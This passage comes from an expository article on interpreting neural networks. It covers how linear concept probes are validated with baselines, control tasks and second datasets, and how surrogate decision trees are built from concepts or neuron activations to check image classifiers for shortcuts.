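Normal probes did little better than guessing on new backgrounds. The mask-trained probes had the lowest normal accuracy and the highest hard accuracy, so choosing probes by normal accuracy would have ruled out the ones that depended least on the background. Ignoring position improved both accuracies for all three types of probe.

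None of these measures is enough on its own. A pasted background creates images unlike any the network was trained on, so part of the drop in hard accuracy may come from the network rather than the probe. The segmentation score can be too low, because an activation in a late layer depends on a large part of the image, and one at a position next to a horse may well respond to the horse. Robustness is the easiest to misread. Two random directions in a space of 100,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a random vector that detects nothing would score about 0.997, higher than any probe in the table.

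Training on masks also changes what a probe responds to. For "car", the normal probe responded to wheels and road, while the mask-trained one responded to shiny metal. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that mask-trained probes tend to respond more to textures spread over the whole object. This could be a problem for "octagonal", because a mask of the sign is mostly red surface and the shape is only visible at the edge.

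### Did the network's training make the concept readable?

A probe needs a baseline even when it responds to exactly the right concept, as the industrial fault data showed. A layer can't add information that its input lacks, but training can make the information already there easier to read.

A concept score can be compared with the score a probe gets from the raw input. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They took concepts from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Because software could label every position, they had up to 100,000 training positions per concept. They trained linear probes on the raw board and on each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks of layers at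 many points during its training.

Probes could predict the number of pieces each player had from the raw board, and from every block at every stage of training, so a high score for that concept isn't evidence of learning. But early in training, probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position very poorly. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes on the tenth block reached an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always giving the average. The probes were trained in the same way each time, so the improvement must come from changes in the network. A second training run gave similar results.

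The probe's high score is good evidence that AlphaZero learned something closely related to Stockfish's evaluation, though not necessarily identical to it. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 where the probe favoured White far more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures because its search handles them separately. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own assessment, which nobody could have seen from a single accuracy figure.

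McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, to check that the probes couldn't separate arbitrary points. This control is weaker than it sounds, because nothing can predict fresh random numbers for new positions. A probe should therefore fail on the test positions however much of the training data it has memorised. The control would mainly catch mistakes such as the same position appearing in both the training and the test data.

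An untrained network of the same design is a fairer comparison than the raw input. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each block outputs 16,384, so a probe on a block has more numbers to use even before training. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained networks to play chess on small boards. In the network for a 6 by 6 board, probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate before training. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the network was large enough, and had enough connections that carry information past intermediate layers, to preserve these concepts by accident.

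Comparison with an untrained network can show that a high score is not evidence of learning, even when the score has passed other controls. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed a network that designs drug-like molecules step by step. Probes predicted a molecule's size almost perfectly and did well on most of the other ten properties, while probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. But when the same probes were run on an untrained copy of the network, every score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. For drug-likeness, which training had rewarded, the two scores were 0.586 and 0.581.

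The comparison used only one untrained copy of the network, but the differences in score are so small that more copies would probably not change the result. The trained network did learn something, since it designs good molecules and the untrained one cannot, but the probes did not measure what training had changed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparison with a randomised network should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In the paper's equivalent for language models, a probe on a network with random weights predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative more accurately than chance. Anyone who compared that score only with chance could wrongly conclude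 that the network had learned about sentiment.

### Can the probe memorise the answers?

A powerful probe may also compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the real task, the probe had to identify a word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" had tag 17 in the training sentences, it had tag 17 in the test sentences too. A probe can therefore do well on the control task by recognising each word and remembering its tag, whereas memorising doesn't help with AlphaZero's random numbers.

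They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The last row of the table is for ELMo's word vectors passed through untrained layers.

| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
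| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the real task, the linear probe and the more powerful one had almost the same accuracy. The control task shows that the more powerful probe could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The comparison with untrained layers also becomes more informative. Probes on ELMo's second layer were barely more accurate than probes on untrained layers, as with the molecules. But memorising was much harder from the second layer, so its probe must have relied less on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the trained layer represents parts of speech. Even when probes on trained and untrained networks score the same, they may be relying on different information.

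Control tasks rely on the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe, which is a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although it had been the most selective of the compared probes on other tests. The cause of a high control score is therefore somewhat uncertain, though a low score is still reassuring.

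For traffic signs, a control task could give a random label to each combination of shape, colour and symbol. If a probe can learn that blue diamonds with a 30 are "yes" and red ones are "no", it could also memorise which combinations are octagonal, without using any general representation of an octagon. Testing the probe on combinations left out of its training images would show whether it had only memorised them.

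### Trying a second concept dataset

A concept vector that stands for the concept should not depend much on which photographs were used to find it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on a scene-recognition network using ADE20k and Pascal, two of the image collections that make up Broden. When they labelled 123 of the network's units with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

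They also trained TCAV concept vectors for 32 concepts that are reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal. The probes worked well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random image with the concept above a random one without it.) But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of about 0.08, so they were nearly at right angles. The vectors for "ceiling", one of the more similar pairs, had a cosine of only 0.27.

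Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the probes disagree because the image collections differ too much. Dogs are in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Some of the disagreement could also arise because a huge number of boundaries fit a small training set. Comparing two probes trained on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much. A high score on one collection did not identify a single direction for the concept, so a safety check should at least test the probe on images from a second source. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept datasets that resemble the network's own training data, but acknowledge that few are available.

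### How much correlation is too much?

Real concept datasets always contain some correlation between concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (December 2025) measured how much correlation the methods tolerate. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known labels for four concepts: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then made two labels, such as "positive" and "science", occur together increasingly often, and tested whether each method could still tell them apart in the activations of two language models.

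Linear probes got worse once the correlation passed about 0.5, but they remained the best method up to about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without concept labels to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. One variant, which learns from the differences between pairs of inputs, stayed stable up to a correlation of 1 but was less accurate than the probes for most of that range.

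In the wheel example, the correlation between wheels and roads is about 0.70, well into the range where the probes got worse. The limit of 0.5 may not apply to photographs, since the experiment used simple artificial sentences and only four concepts. But with labels for both concepts, it is easy to calculate the correlation and the score that the accompanying feature would achieve alone, which was 85% for the road. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a similar control when it probes language models for signs that they saw test questions in training. It compares the probe with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

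A better approach is to remove the correlation from the dataset, as Dankworth and colleagues did by combining shapes, colours and symbols freely. This isn't always possible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so the two concepts can't vary independently in that position. Mueller and colleagues separated concepts in the activations but still could not control them separately, because strengthening the feature for one concept often changed others too.

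### When a low score is misleading

A probe can also miss a concept the network has learned, as with the numerals on speed limit signs. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a linear probe can fail even if every concept has its own direction, because the directions may overlap.

A concept's score can depend heavily on which layer is tested. In AlphaZero, the scores for threats and for differences in piece count peaked in an early block and then fell sharply, so a check of the last layer alone would have missed this information. McGrath and colleagues think the later blocks either discarded it after using it or encoded it in a more complicated way.

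The probe's own restrictions can lower the score too. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Suppose a filter is active at the opponent's queen whenever the player can capture it. The probe needs a weight for every square where that might happen, but the penalty may leave weights only for the most common ones. The probe would then miss captures on unusual squares even though the network encodes the concept perfectly. Poorly chosen labels can also lower the score. Linear probes on the Othello network worked poorly until researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs".

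Ramaswamy and colleagues give low scores more weight. They found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale that corrects for how rare each item is, the class "bathroom" scored 43, while the concepts "toilet", "bathtub" and "screen door" scored 40, 11 and 10. They argue that a network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by way of objects it recognises less well. However, the comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear probe on a network trained for something else. A network can also identify a scene reliably by combining several objects that it recognises poorly.

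A low score is most informative when the task clearly requires the concept, because the score then needs an explanation. Hammersborg and Strümke found such a case on their smallest board, which had 4 by 5 squares. Perfect play on that board leads to a draw, and their network drew almost all its games. Yet probes could barely detect whether its king was in check, even though being in check severely limits the legal moves. They suspect that the concept matters less on a board with so few moves to choose from. The network may instead have encoded check in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A sensible next step would be to try a non-linear probe, with a control task to measure how much the probe can memorise.

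## How is a decision tree built from a network's concepts?

A probe score describes one concept at a time, so it can't show whether a network joins "red" and "octagonal" with "and" or with "or". A surrogate tree can, if it matches the network's outputs closely enough. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes an early program for building one, TREPAN (1996), which queried a trained model for its predictions and fitted a decision tree to them. The questions in that tree were about the model's input variables. In a photograph these are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel explains very little. Questions about individual filters are also hard to understand unless someone works out what each filter responds to. Researchers therefore built trees whose questions are about concepts.

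### From probes to a tree

Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its final layer, so that it sorted photographs into a few everyday classes, and then built a tree in four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe for each Broden concept with at least 1,000 labelled images, which left about 200 concepts. An image counted as showing a concept if any of its pixels had that label, and each probe trained on equal numbers of images with and without the concept.
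2. They discarded every probe with a validation accuracy below 75%.
3. They ran the everyday photographs through the network and applied the remaining probes to its activations. This turned each photograph into a list of yes/no answers, such as "wheel: yes, eyebrow: no, sky: yes".
4. They trained a decision tree to predict the network's own answer from this list, whether or not that answer was right.

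Chyung and colleagues tried this on each of ResNet-50's four main blocks of layers. Probes on the third block had the highest average accuracy, 0.844, and the trees built on them agreed best with the network. Colours were the easiest concepts to detect, but probes for "sky", "building" and "head" were also accurate. The 75% cut-off is lenient, since the probe in the wheel example that detected only roads scored 85% and would have passed.

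With four classes (flowers, dogs, cars and people), a five-level tree, which has at most five questions on any path, gave the same answer as the network for 91.34% of the images. Agreement improved quickly at first as the trees got deeper, but the gains flattened out beyond about ten levels. For the four classes, the five-level tree already agreed with the network almost as often as deeper trees did. It is also much easier to read, because it has at most 32 end points, while a ten-level tree can have 1,024.

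In the five-level tree, a wheel leads to "car", and an eyebrow without a wheel leads to "person". Most people would list wheels as a required concept for cars, but a wheel is enough to identify a car here only because the other classes are flowers, dogs and people. The full collection of photographs also included motorbikes and aeroplanes, which have wheels too. The tree therefore shows how to tell cars from the other three classes in these photographs, which is easier than recognising a car. An eyebrow is a good sign of a person but not a requirement, since it isn't visible when a person is seen from behind.

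### How the algorithm chooses a question

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual for the software that Chyung and colleagues used, describes how the algorithm builds a tree. It starts with all the images in one group. For each concept, it divides the group into images with and without that concept and calculates how mixed the network's answers are in the two parts. It keeps the division that leaves the least mixture, then repeats the process within each part. It stops when all the images in a part have the same answer, when the tree reaches its maximum depth or when too few images remain.

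The usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity:

H = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)

Here p_k is the share of images in the group that the network assigns to class k. H is 0 when they all belong to one class. The impurity left after a question is the average for the two parts, weighted by their size:

G = (n_yes / n) · H_yes + (n_no / n) · H_no

Suppose the network classifies eight images as four cars, two people and two dogs. The impurity is

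½ · ½ + ¼ · ¾ + ¼ · ¾ = 0.625

Suppose also that the probes find wheels in all four cars, fur in both dogs, eyebrows in both people, and none of these anywhere else.

| Question | Images with "yes" | Images with "no" | Impurity left | Impurity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel? | 4 cars | 2 people, 2 dogs | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Fur? | 2 dogs | 4 cars, 2 people | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| Eyebrow? | 2 people | 4 cars, 2 dogs | 0.333 | 0.292 |

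"Wheel" comes first because it removes the most impurity, which it does because cars are the most common class here. With four dogs and two cars, "fur" would have come first, even if the network worked the same way. The order of the questions therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the network.

People and dogs remain, and either "fur" or "eyebrow" separates them perfectly. The tree needs only one of the two, so if "fur" were missing from the tree, we couldn't tell whether the network uses fur.

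A single probe error can change the whole tree. If the wheel probe misses one of the four cars, the "no" group contains a car, two people and two dogs, with an impurity of 0.64. Splitting on "wheel" now reduces impurity by only 0.225, less than splitting on "fur" or "eyebrow". The algorithm therefore splits on one of those first and the other second, which separates all eight images by class without using wheels. The network hasn't changed, and the new tree agrees with it as well as the old one did.

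The manual warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) mentions this problem in CNN2DT, an earlier system whose trees changed structure with the number of training images. It therefore makes sense to build several trees from different samples of images and see which questions recur.

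The algorithm also chooses each split without considering the splits that could follow. For example, a "mismatched sign" is red or octagonal but not both. If all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, half the signs are mismatched. Splitting the signs by colour leaves two groups that are each still half mismatched, and so does splitting them by shape. Neither split reduces impurity, so the algorithm may choose an unrelated concept that reduces it slightly by chance, even though splitting by colour and then by shape would classify every sign correctly.

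### Finding the concepts automatically

Chyung and colleagues could only use concepts that someone had already labelled. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) lists several other concept trees, including two, ACDTE and TreeICE, that extract their concepts automatically.

In *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*, Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021) introduced ACDTE, which builds a separate tree for each image it explains. They tested it on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. For each image, they drew 1,000 random photographs from ADE20k and kept the 100 whose activations were most similar to the image's. They cut these photographs into segments, ran each segment through the network and grouped the segments by their activations, so that pieces of sea, for example, would end up together. A group counted as a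 concept if it was large enough. Much as before, they then trained a linear probe for each concept and a tree on the network's answers for the 100 photographs.

In one example, the network classified a photograph as a coast, and the tree's path to that answer was "mountain" and then "sea". ACDTE also searches the tree for counterfactuals, which are changes to the image's concepts that would change the answer. It chooses the path with the fewest conditions the image doesn't meet. In this tree, a mountain without sea leads to "snowy mountain" if there are trees and to "highway" if there are none.

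The path to "highway" doesn't include a road, so it is very unlikely to be how the network recognises highways. More likely, the highway pictures among the 100 photographs were the ones left over after the other questions. The counterfactual is also only the tree's prediction. Testing it would require editing the sea out of the photograph and running the network again, which Elshawi and colleagues did not do.

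The evaluation of ACDTE used 1,000 images from 30 kinds of scene. At a depth of 10, the trees had an average fidelity (F1 score) of 0.87 on their own training photographs and gave the same answer as the network for 91% of the images they were meant to explain. The 91% figure is more informative because the trees were not trained on those images.

To test whether the extracted concepts mattered, Elshawi and colleagues removed the ten concepts whose segments were most tightly grouped and rebuilt the trees. Accuracy on the training photographs fell from 92.4% to 75.3%. The drop shows that the trees depended on those concepts, but not that the network did, because its activations stayed the same throughout.

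ACDTE also discards groups with few segments, which keeps the tree simple. Elshawi and colleagues give the example of lamps, which appear in few of the bedroom pictures. Discarding rare concepts is a serious drawback for a safety check. Stop signs could be rare among 100 street scenes, and ACDTE might discard them before building the tree. Their absence from the tree would then not show whether the network had learned to recognize them.

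TreeICE, the method of Mutahar and Miller, instead finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. It writes the activations in a convolutional layer approximately as a product of two smaller tables of numbers:

A ≈ S · D

Each row of A holds the activations of all filters at one position in one image. D is a short list of directions in activation space, and S gives the amount of each direction at each position. None of the numbers can be negative, so the directions cannot cancel each other out. They therefore tend to correspond to parts of a whole, such as a bird's eye or yellow body. Each direction is treated as a concept, and an image's score for that concept is the average amount of the direction over all positions in the image. The tree's questions compare these scores with thresholds. Each concept is shown in the tree as five images with high scores, and the reader has to work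 out what they have in common.

Mutahar and Miller tested TreeICE on a network that identifies bird species, comparing its trees with a linear model that adds up weighted concept scores. Averaged over different numbers of concepts and species, fidelity was 78.71% for the trees and 88.93% for the linear model. The comparison favours the linear model, which took its weights from the network's final layer. With only five concepts, however, the linear model's fidelity fell to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the trees' fidelity stayed above 50%.

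### Can people use the trees?

Mutahar and Miller also tested their explanations on 70 people recruited online. Half used trees and half used the linear model. After three worked examples, each participant looked at six photographs of birds and predicted which of four species the network would choose. Participants using trees were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for those using the linear model (p = 0.02). They were also more confident, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5 instead of 3.3. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two groups.

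People predicted the network's answers better from trees, even though the trees had matched the network less often in the computer experiments. But the network identified the birds correctly about 98% of the time, so participants could do well by identifying the bird themselves, without learning anything about when the network fails.

Elshawi and colleagues asked 30 people which of four concepts contributed most to the network's classification of a scene. On average, 85% chose the tree's top concept, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the concepts make sense to people, but agreement with people is a poor measure of how well a tree reveals shortcuts. If a network recognised horses by a copyright tag, an accurate tree would have the tag near the top, but few people would choose it.

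A more useful experiment would give people a network with a known fault and measure how many find it. *VisionLogic* (2025) comes closer to this. It describes an image network's decisions as logical statements about which features are active, and uses ablation to link those features to image regions. In tasks that included detecting bias, participants understood the network significantly better with these explanations than with those from two earlier concept-based methods.

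### Necessary and sufficient concepts

Trees become hard to read when there are many classes. *Cause and Effect* built one for a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, and it was too long to print in full. A separate tree for each class is easier to read, and the paper shows one for "zen garden". The paper also directly measures whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class.

The method copies all the layers after the one under examination, including their weights, and retrains the copy to detect the concept, instead of using a linear probe. If the copy can't detect the concept, the original layers couldn't have used it either, assuming that retraining finds suitable weights when they exist. Success is weaker evidence about the original layers, because the copy is a powerful probe and may have learned the concept during retraining.

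To test whether "octagonal" is necessary for "stop sign", the method looks for counterexamples, which are images that the network classifies as stop signs although the copy finds no octagon. Suppose that among 100 images there are 40 with both, 55 with neither and 5 counterexamples. The method calculates

P = 40 / (40 + 5) = 0.89

R = 55 / (55 + 5) = 0.92

and combines them in an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R) = 0.90. Both outputs are really probabilities, so the method repeats the calculation for every threshold t. An image is a counterexample if the class has a probability above t and the concept has one below 1 − t. The final score is the area under the curve of F1 scores. A score near 1 means there are few counterexamples, 0.5 means no measurable relationship, and a lower score is evidence against the condition. Swapping the class and the concept tests whether the concept is sufficient. Replacing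 the concept's probability with 1 minus that probability tests whether its absence is necessary.

*Cause and Effect* tested this on a network trained on pictures of dogs and cats with the correct word written on them. The caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". In a network trained with random captions, the method found no such relationship.

Another experiment used test images in which half the captions were wrong, so that animals and captions were no longer correlated. The method gave a score of 0.96 to the condition that a picture captioned "cat" is not classified as a dog. For every image, a measure similar to TCAV's wrongly indicated that moving the activations towards the concept "cat caption" would make the answer "dog" more likely.

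The wrong captions make this experiment convincing. The measures only count how often two outputs occur together, although the paper calls them causal. If every dog in the test images had a "dog" caption, a network that ignored captions could still get a high score. Such pairings are common in ordinary photographs, so a high score on those is much weaker evidence.

### What a reviewer looks for

A reviewer first checks whether any required concept is missing from the tree. A concept may be missing even though the network has learned it, because its probe failed or another concept separated the same images equally well. The images may also make the concept unnecessary. On real roads, "octagonal" is enough to separate stop signs from all others, so the algorithm doesn't need to split on "red", however the network treats colour. Artificial signs that include blue octagons, like those of Dankworth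 and colleagues, would show whether the network also uses "red" to recognise stop signs.

An irrelevant concept is most worrying near the tree's root, which is the first question and so applies to every image. If the tree for a pedestrian detector starts with "pavement", the detector may be relying on pavements to find people. It would then be likely to miss someone crossing a motorway.

The concept name attached to a question in the tree may be wrong. *Cause and Effect* examined the concept detectors of an earlier method and found that the ones for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a horse race track. The earlier method had used these detectors unchecked and ranked "elephant" as the fifth most important concept for recognising a raft. Looking at the images with the highest detector outputs would have exposed the mistake. Even if the name is correct,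 the network may encode the concept without using it, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out.

A tree can also combine the right concepts incorrectly. The next table shows the outputs of two trees that both test for "octagonal" and then, where necessary, "red".

| Sign | Tree for "red and octagonal" | Tree for "red or octagonal" |
|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | stop sign | stop sign |
| Blue octagon | other sign | stop sign |
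| Red circle | other sign | stop sign |
| Blue circle | other sign | other sign |

Both trees contain the same concepts in the same order, so the reviewer has to follow each path to its answer to find the fault, which a list of the concepts would not show.

The order of the questions often doesn't matter. The "and" tree gives the same answers whether it starts with shape or colour. But order does matter when an early answer ends the path too soon. If a driving tree starts with "green light?" and goes straight from "yes" to "drive on", it skips the question about pedestrians, which would endanger anyone still crossing when the light changes.

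Experts may also know which answer a concept should favour, even if they can't write down a complete rule. *Cause and Effect* used this kind of knowledge to examine a network that grades osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4. The data consisted of 16,249 X-rays labelled for signs of the disease. More signs generally mean a more severe case, and in the tree, the branches where a sign was present usually led to higher grades. The exceptions would be worth showing to a radiologist. The X-rays were also marked L or R for the left or right leg. A tree limited to medical signs can't show whether the network uses the letter, so a reviewer should add concepts for likely shortcuts as well as the required ones.

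Another precaution is to test which concepts affect the network before building the tree. In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this for a network that diagnoses three conditions from chest X-rays. They took their concepts from radiologists' written reports and found the units that best predicted each one. They then generated an altered version of each X-ray that reversed the network's diagnosis. To measure a concept's effect, they ran the network on the original X-ray, replaced the activations of that concept's units with those from the altered X-ray, and recorded how much the output changed.

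The concepts with the largest effects were ones that clinicians associate with the three conditions. Singla and colleagues built trees from the top-ranked concepts and found that recall, the share of positive cases a tree identifies, rose as they added the first concepts and then fell as they added less relevant ones. Their ranking is better evidence that the network uses a concept than a probe score alone is, but it doesn't confirm the tree's paths, because each path combines several concepts and they changed the units for only one concept at a time.

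More recent work also builds the structure into the model itself. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) compares a decision tree over concepts with a model that uses radiologists' table of which signs go with which diseases. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds a tree of concepts into an image classifier, so the tree is part of the classifier's calculation instead of an imitation of it. Surrogate trees are still needed because their main purpose is to check a network that is already in use, and neither approach can do that.

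## What do trees built on unlabelled neurons show?

A concept tree can contain only the concepts that its builders supply. Researchers can instead let the tree split on the activations of individual units (neurons), then examine what each split separates. This method needs no concept labels, and the tree can include shortcuts that nobody thought of, but its splits have no names.

A tree built on unlabelled neurons takes the network's activations as input. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, instead trained a soft decision tree on pixels. Each split computes the probability of going right as σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of pixels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the tree classified 94.45% of the test images correctly after training on the true labels, and 96.76% after training on a mixture of the true labels and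 their neural network's outputs. The network itself classified 99.21% correctly.

One split in a smaller tree responds to the two areas of ink that would turn a 3 into an 8. That is a sensible way to tell the digits apart, but it isn't evidence about the network. Frosst and Hinton wanted a model that could replace the network rather than check it, and they acknowledge that the tree works completely differently from the network.

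### Grouping neurons into factors

Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016), in *TreeView*, built an early tree on a network's hidden layers. Several neurons often capture the same aspect of the data, so they grouped the neurons first:

1. They sorted the neurons of a layer into groups, called factors, with similar activations across the training data.
2. For each factor, they clustered the training examples by their activations. Each example then had one cluster number per factor.
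3. They trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict each cluster number from the input.
4. They trained a single decision tree on the cluster numbers as a surrogate for the network.

The experiment used 2,310 small patches of outdoor photographs in seven classes, such as grass, sky and cement. The network took 19 measurements of each patch as input and had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons. It classified 96% of the patches correctly, and the tree classified 94% correctly.

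For one patch, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window, but ruling out cement took three more factors. For a window the network misclassified, the factors did not clearly separate "window" from "foliage". This suggests the mistake arose in the hidden layers, before the final step.

The network and the tree may agree less often than their accuracies suggest. With error rates of 4% and 6%, they could disagree on as many as 10% of the patches. Also, instead of the activations themselves, the tree receives cluster numbers that the forest predicted from the input. If the forest predicts the wrong cluster for a patch, the tree describes a state that the network was not in for that patch.

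### Neurons that are on or off

Many networks use a nonlinear function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron is then either off (zero) or on (positive). Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, recorded only these states, which gave each image a string of ones and zeros, called its encoding, at every layer. They labelled each distinct encoding with the most common class among the images that shared it, then trained an ordinary decision tree on these labelled encodings. Each split in the tree tests whether a particular neuron, such as neuron 66, is on.

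The main MNIST networks had ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The table shows averages over three networks, with and without pruning. Pruning here means dropping every encoding shared by fewer than 100 of the 55,000 training images.

| Hidden layer | Distinct encodings | Splits | Test accuracy | Splits after pruning | Test accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% | no tree | no tree |
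| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% | 6 | 61.05% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% | 9 | 94.79% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% | 9 | 96.41% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% | 9 | 97.28% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own encoding. By the last layer, most images of a digit share one of a few encodings, and the tree has nine splits, the fewest that can separate ten digits. In one last-layer tree, the first split is on neuron 66, which appears to be on only for zeros, while other neurons are on for several digits.

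A neuron that is active only for zeros is almost the network's answer, so we learn little from it about how the network recognised the zero. Loops and strokes are more likely to appear in earlier layers, but the trees built on those layers are far too large to read.

Pruning makes the trees smaller but less accurate on unusual images. Mouton and Davel found that some splits in an unpruned fifth-layer tree served only to classify a few oddly written digits. In the fourth layer, pruning reduces the splits from 33 to 9 but raises the error rate from 2.2% to 5.2%. In the third layer, a tree with six splits has only seven end points, so it cannot give all ten answers.

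On/off states also discard the strength of each activation. In a narrower network with 20 neurons per layer, four unusual fives had the same fifth-layer encoding as 3,221 threes, so the tree has to classify them all as threes. The network classified every training image correctly, so it must have used activation strength to tell these fives from the threes.

### Splitting on several neurons at once

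Trees that test one neuron at a time work badly on larger image networks. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) retrained VGG16 to recognise 16 ImageNet classes and examined its last convolutional layer. They counted each filter at each position as a separate neuron, 8,192 in total.

Their solution was an oblique tree, in which each split compares a weighted sum of several neurons with a threshold. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that oblique splits can capture complex relationships with fewer nodes, but are harder to interpret if many of the weights are not zero. Hada and colleagues therefore trained the tree T to minimise

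E = Σ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first sum measures the errors on the training images, where zₙ is the list of activations for image n and yₙ its class. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights in every split. A larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero.

Training starts with a full tree of random splits and improves it from the bottom up. For every image that reaches a split, the algorithm works out which branch leads to the better answer under the current tree. It then fits a sparse linear classifier to send images down those branches, and repeats the whole process many times.

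| Tree | Nodes | Neurons used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per split | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |
| Oblique, λ = 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 7.6% |
| Oblique, λ = 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 7.9% |
| Oblique, λ = 33 | 31 | 408 | 9.6% |

The network's own test error was 6.8%. Hada and colleagues trained the trees on the true labels instead of the network's answers, but the two differed on only 0.2% of the training images.

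The smallest tree has one leaf per class, and its branches seem to group classes by background. Warplanes, airliners, school buses, fire engines and sports cars share a branch. Container ships and speedboats share another with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs. Goldfish, which the training pictures show in bowls, are on their own. Background is a likelier explanation for the first group than metal surfaces and hard edges, because container ships are also metal but are on a different branch. Hada and colleagues warn that the network might misclassify a bald eagle standing on a road, but they did not test this.

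### Using the tree to change the network's answer

The weights in an oblique tree also predict what will happen if someone changes the activations. A split sends an image to the right if w · z + b is at least zero. The activations z are never negative, and b was practically zero in these trees. Suppose the sum is

0.6z₁ + 0.3z₂ − 0.8z₃

An image with activations of 1, 1 and 2 has a score of −0.7 and goes left. If we set z₃ to zero, the score cannot be negative, so every image goes right. Setting neurons to zero in this way at each split on the path to "Siberian husky" sends every image to that class.

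These changes are certain to work in the tree, but not necessarily in VGG16. Hada and colleagues made the same changes in VGG16, also slightly raised the activations that favoured the chosen path, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Whichever of the 16 classes they chose, the altered network gave that class as its answer for almost all images. The changes depended on only about 200 of the 8,192 neurons. Masks meant to stop the network from ever choosing a class also worked, though better for some classes than for others.

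These ablations are much better evidence about the network than the tree's accuracy. *Neurosymbolic Learning With Random Forest* (Barnišin and Popelínský, 2025) trained forests on the activations of GoogLeNet, another image network. Training on a random 1–10% of a layer's neurons often gave the same accuracy as training on the whole layer. So a neuron's appearance in an accurate tree doesn't show that it is special.

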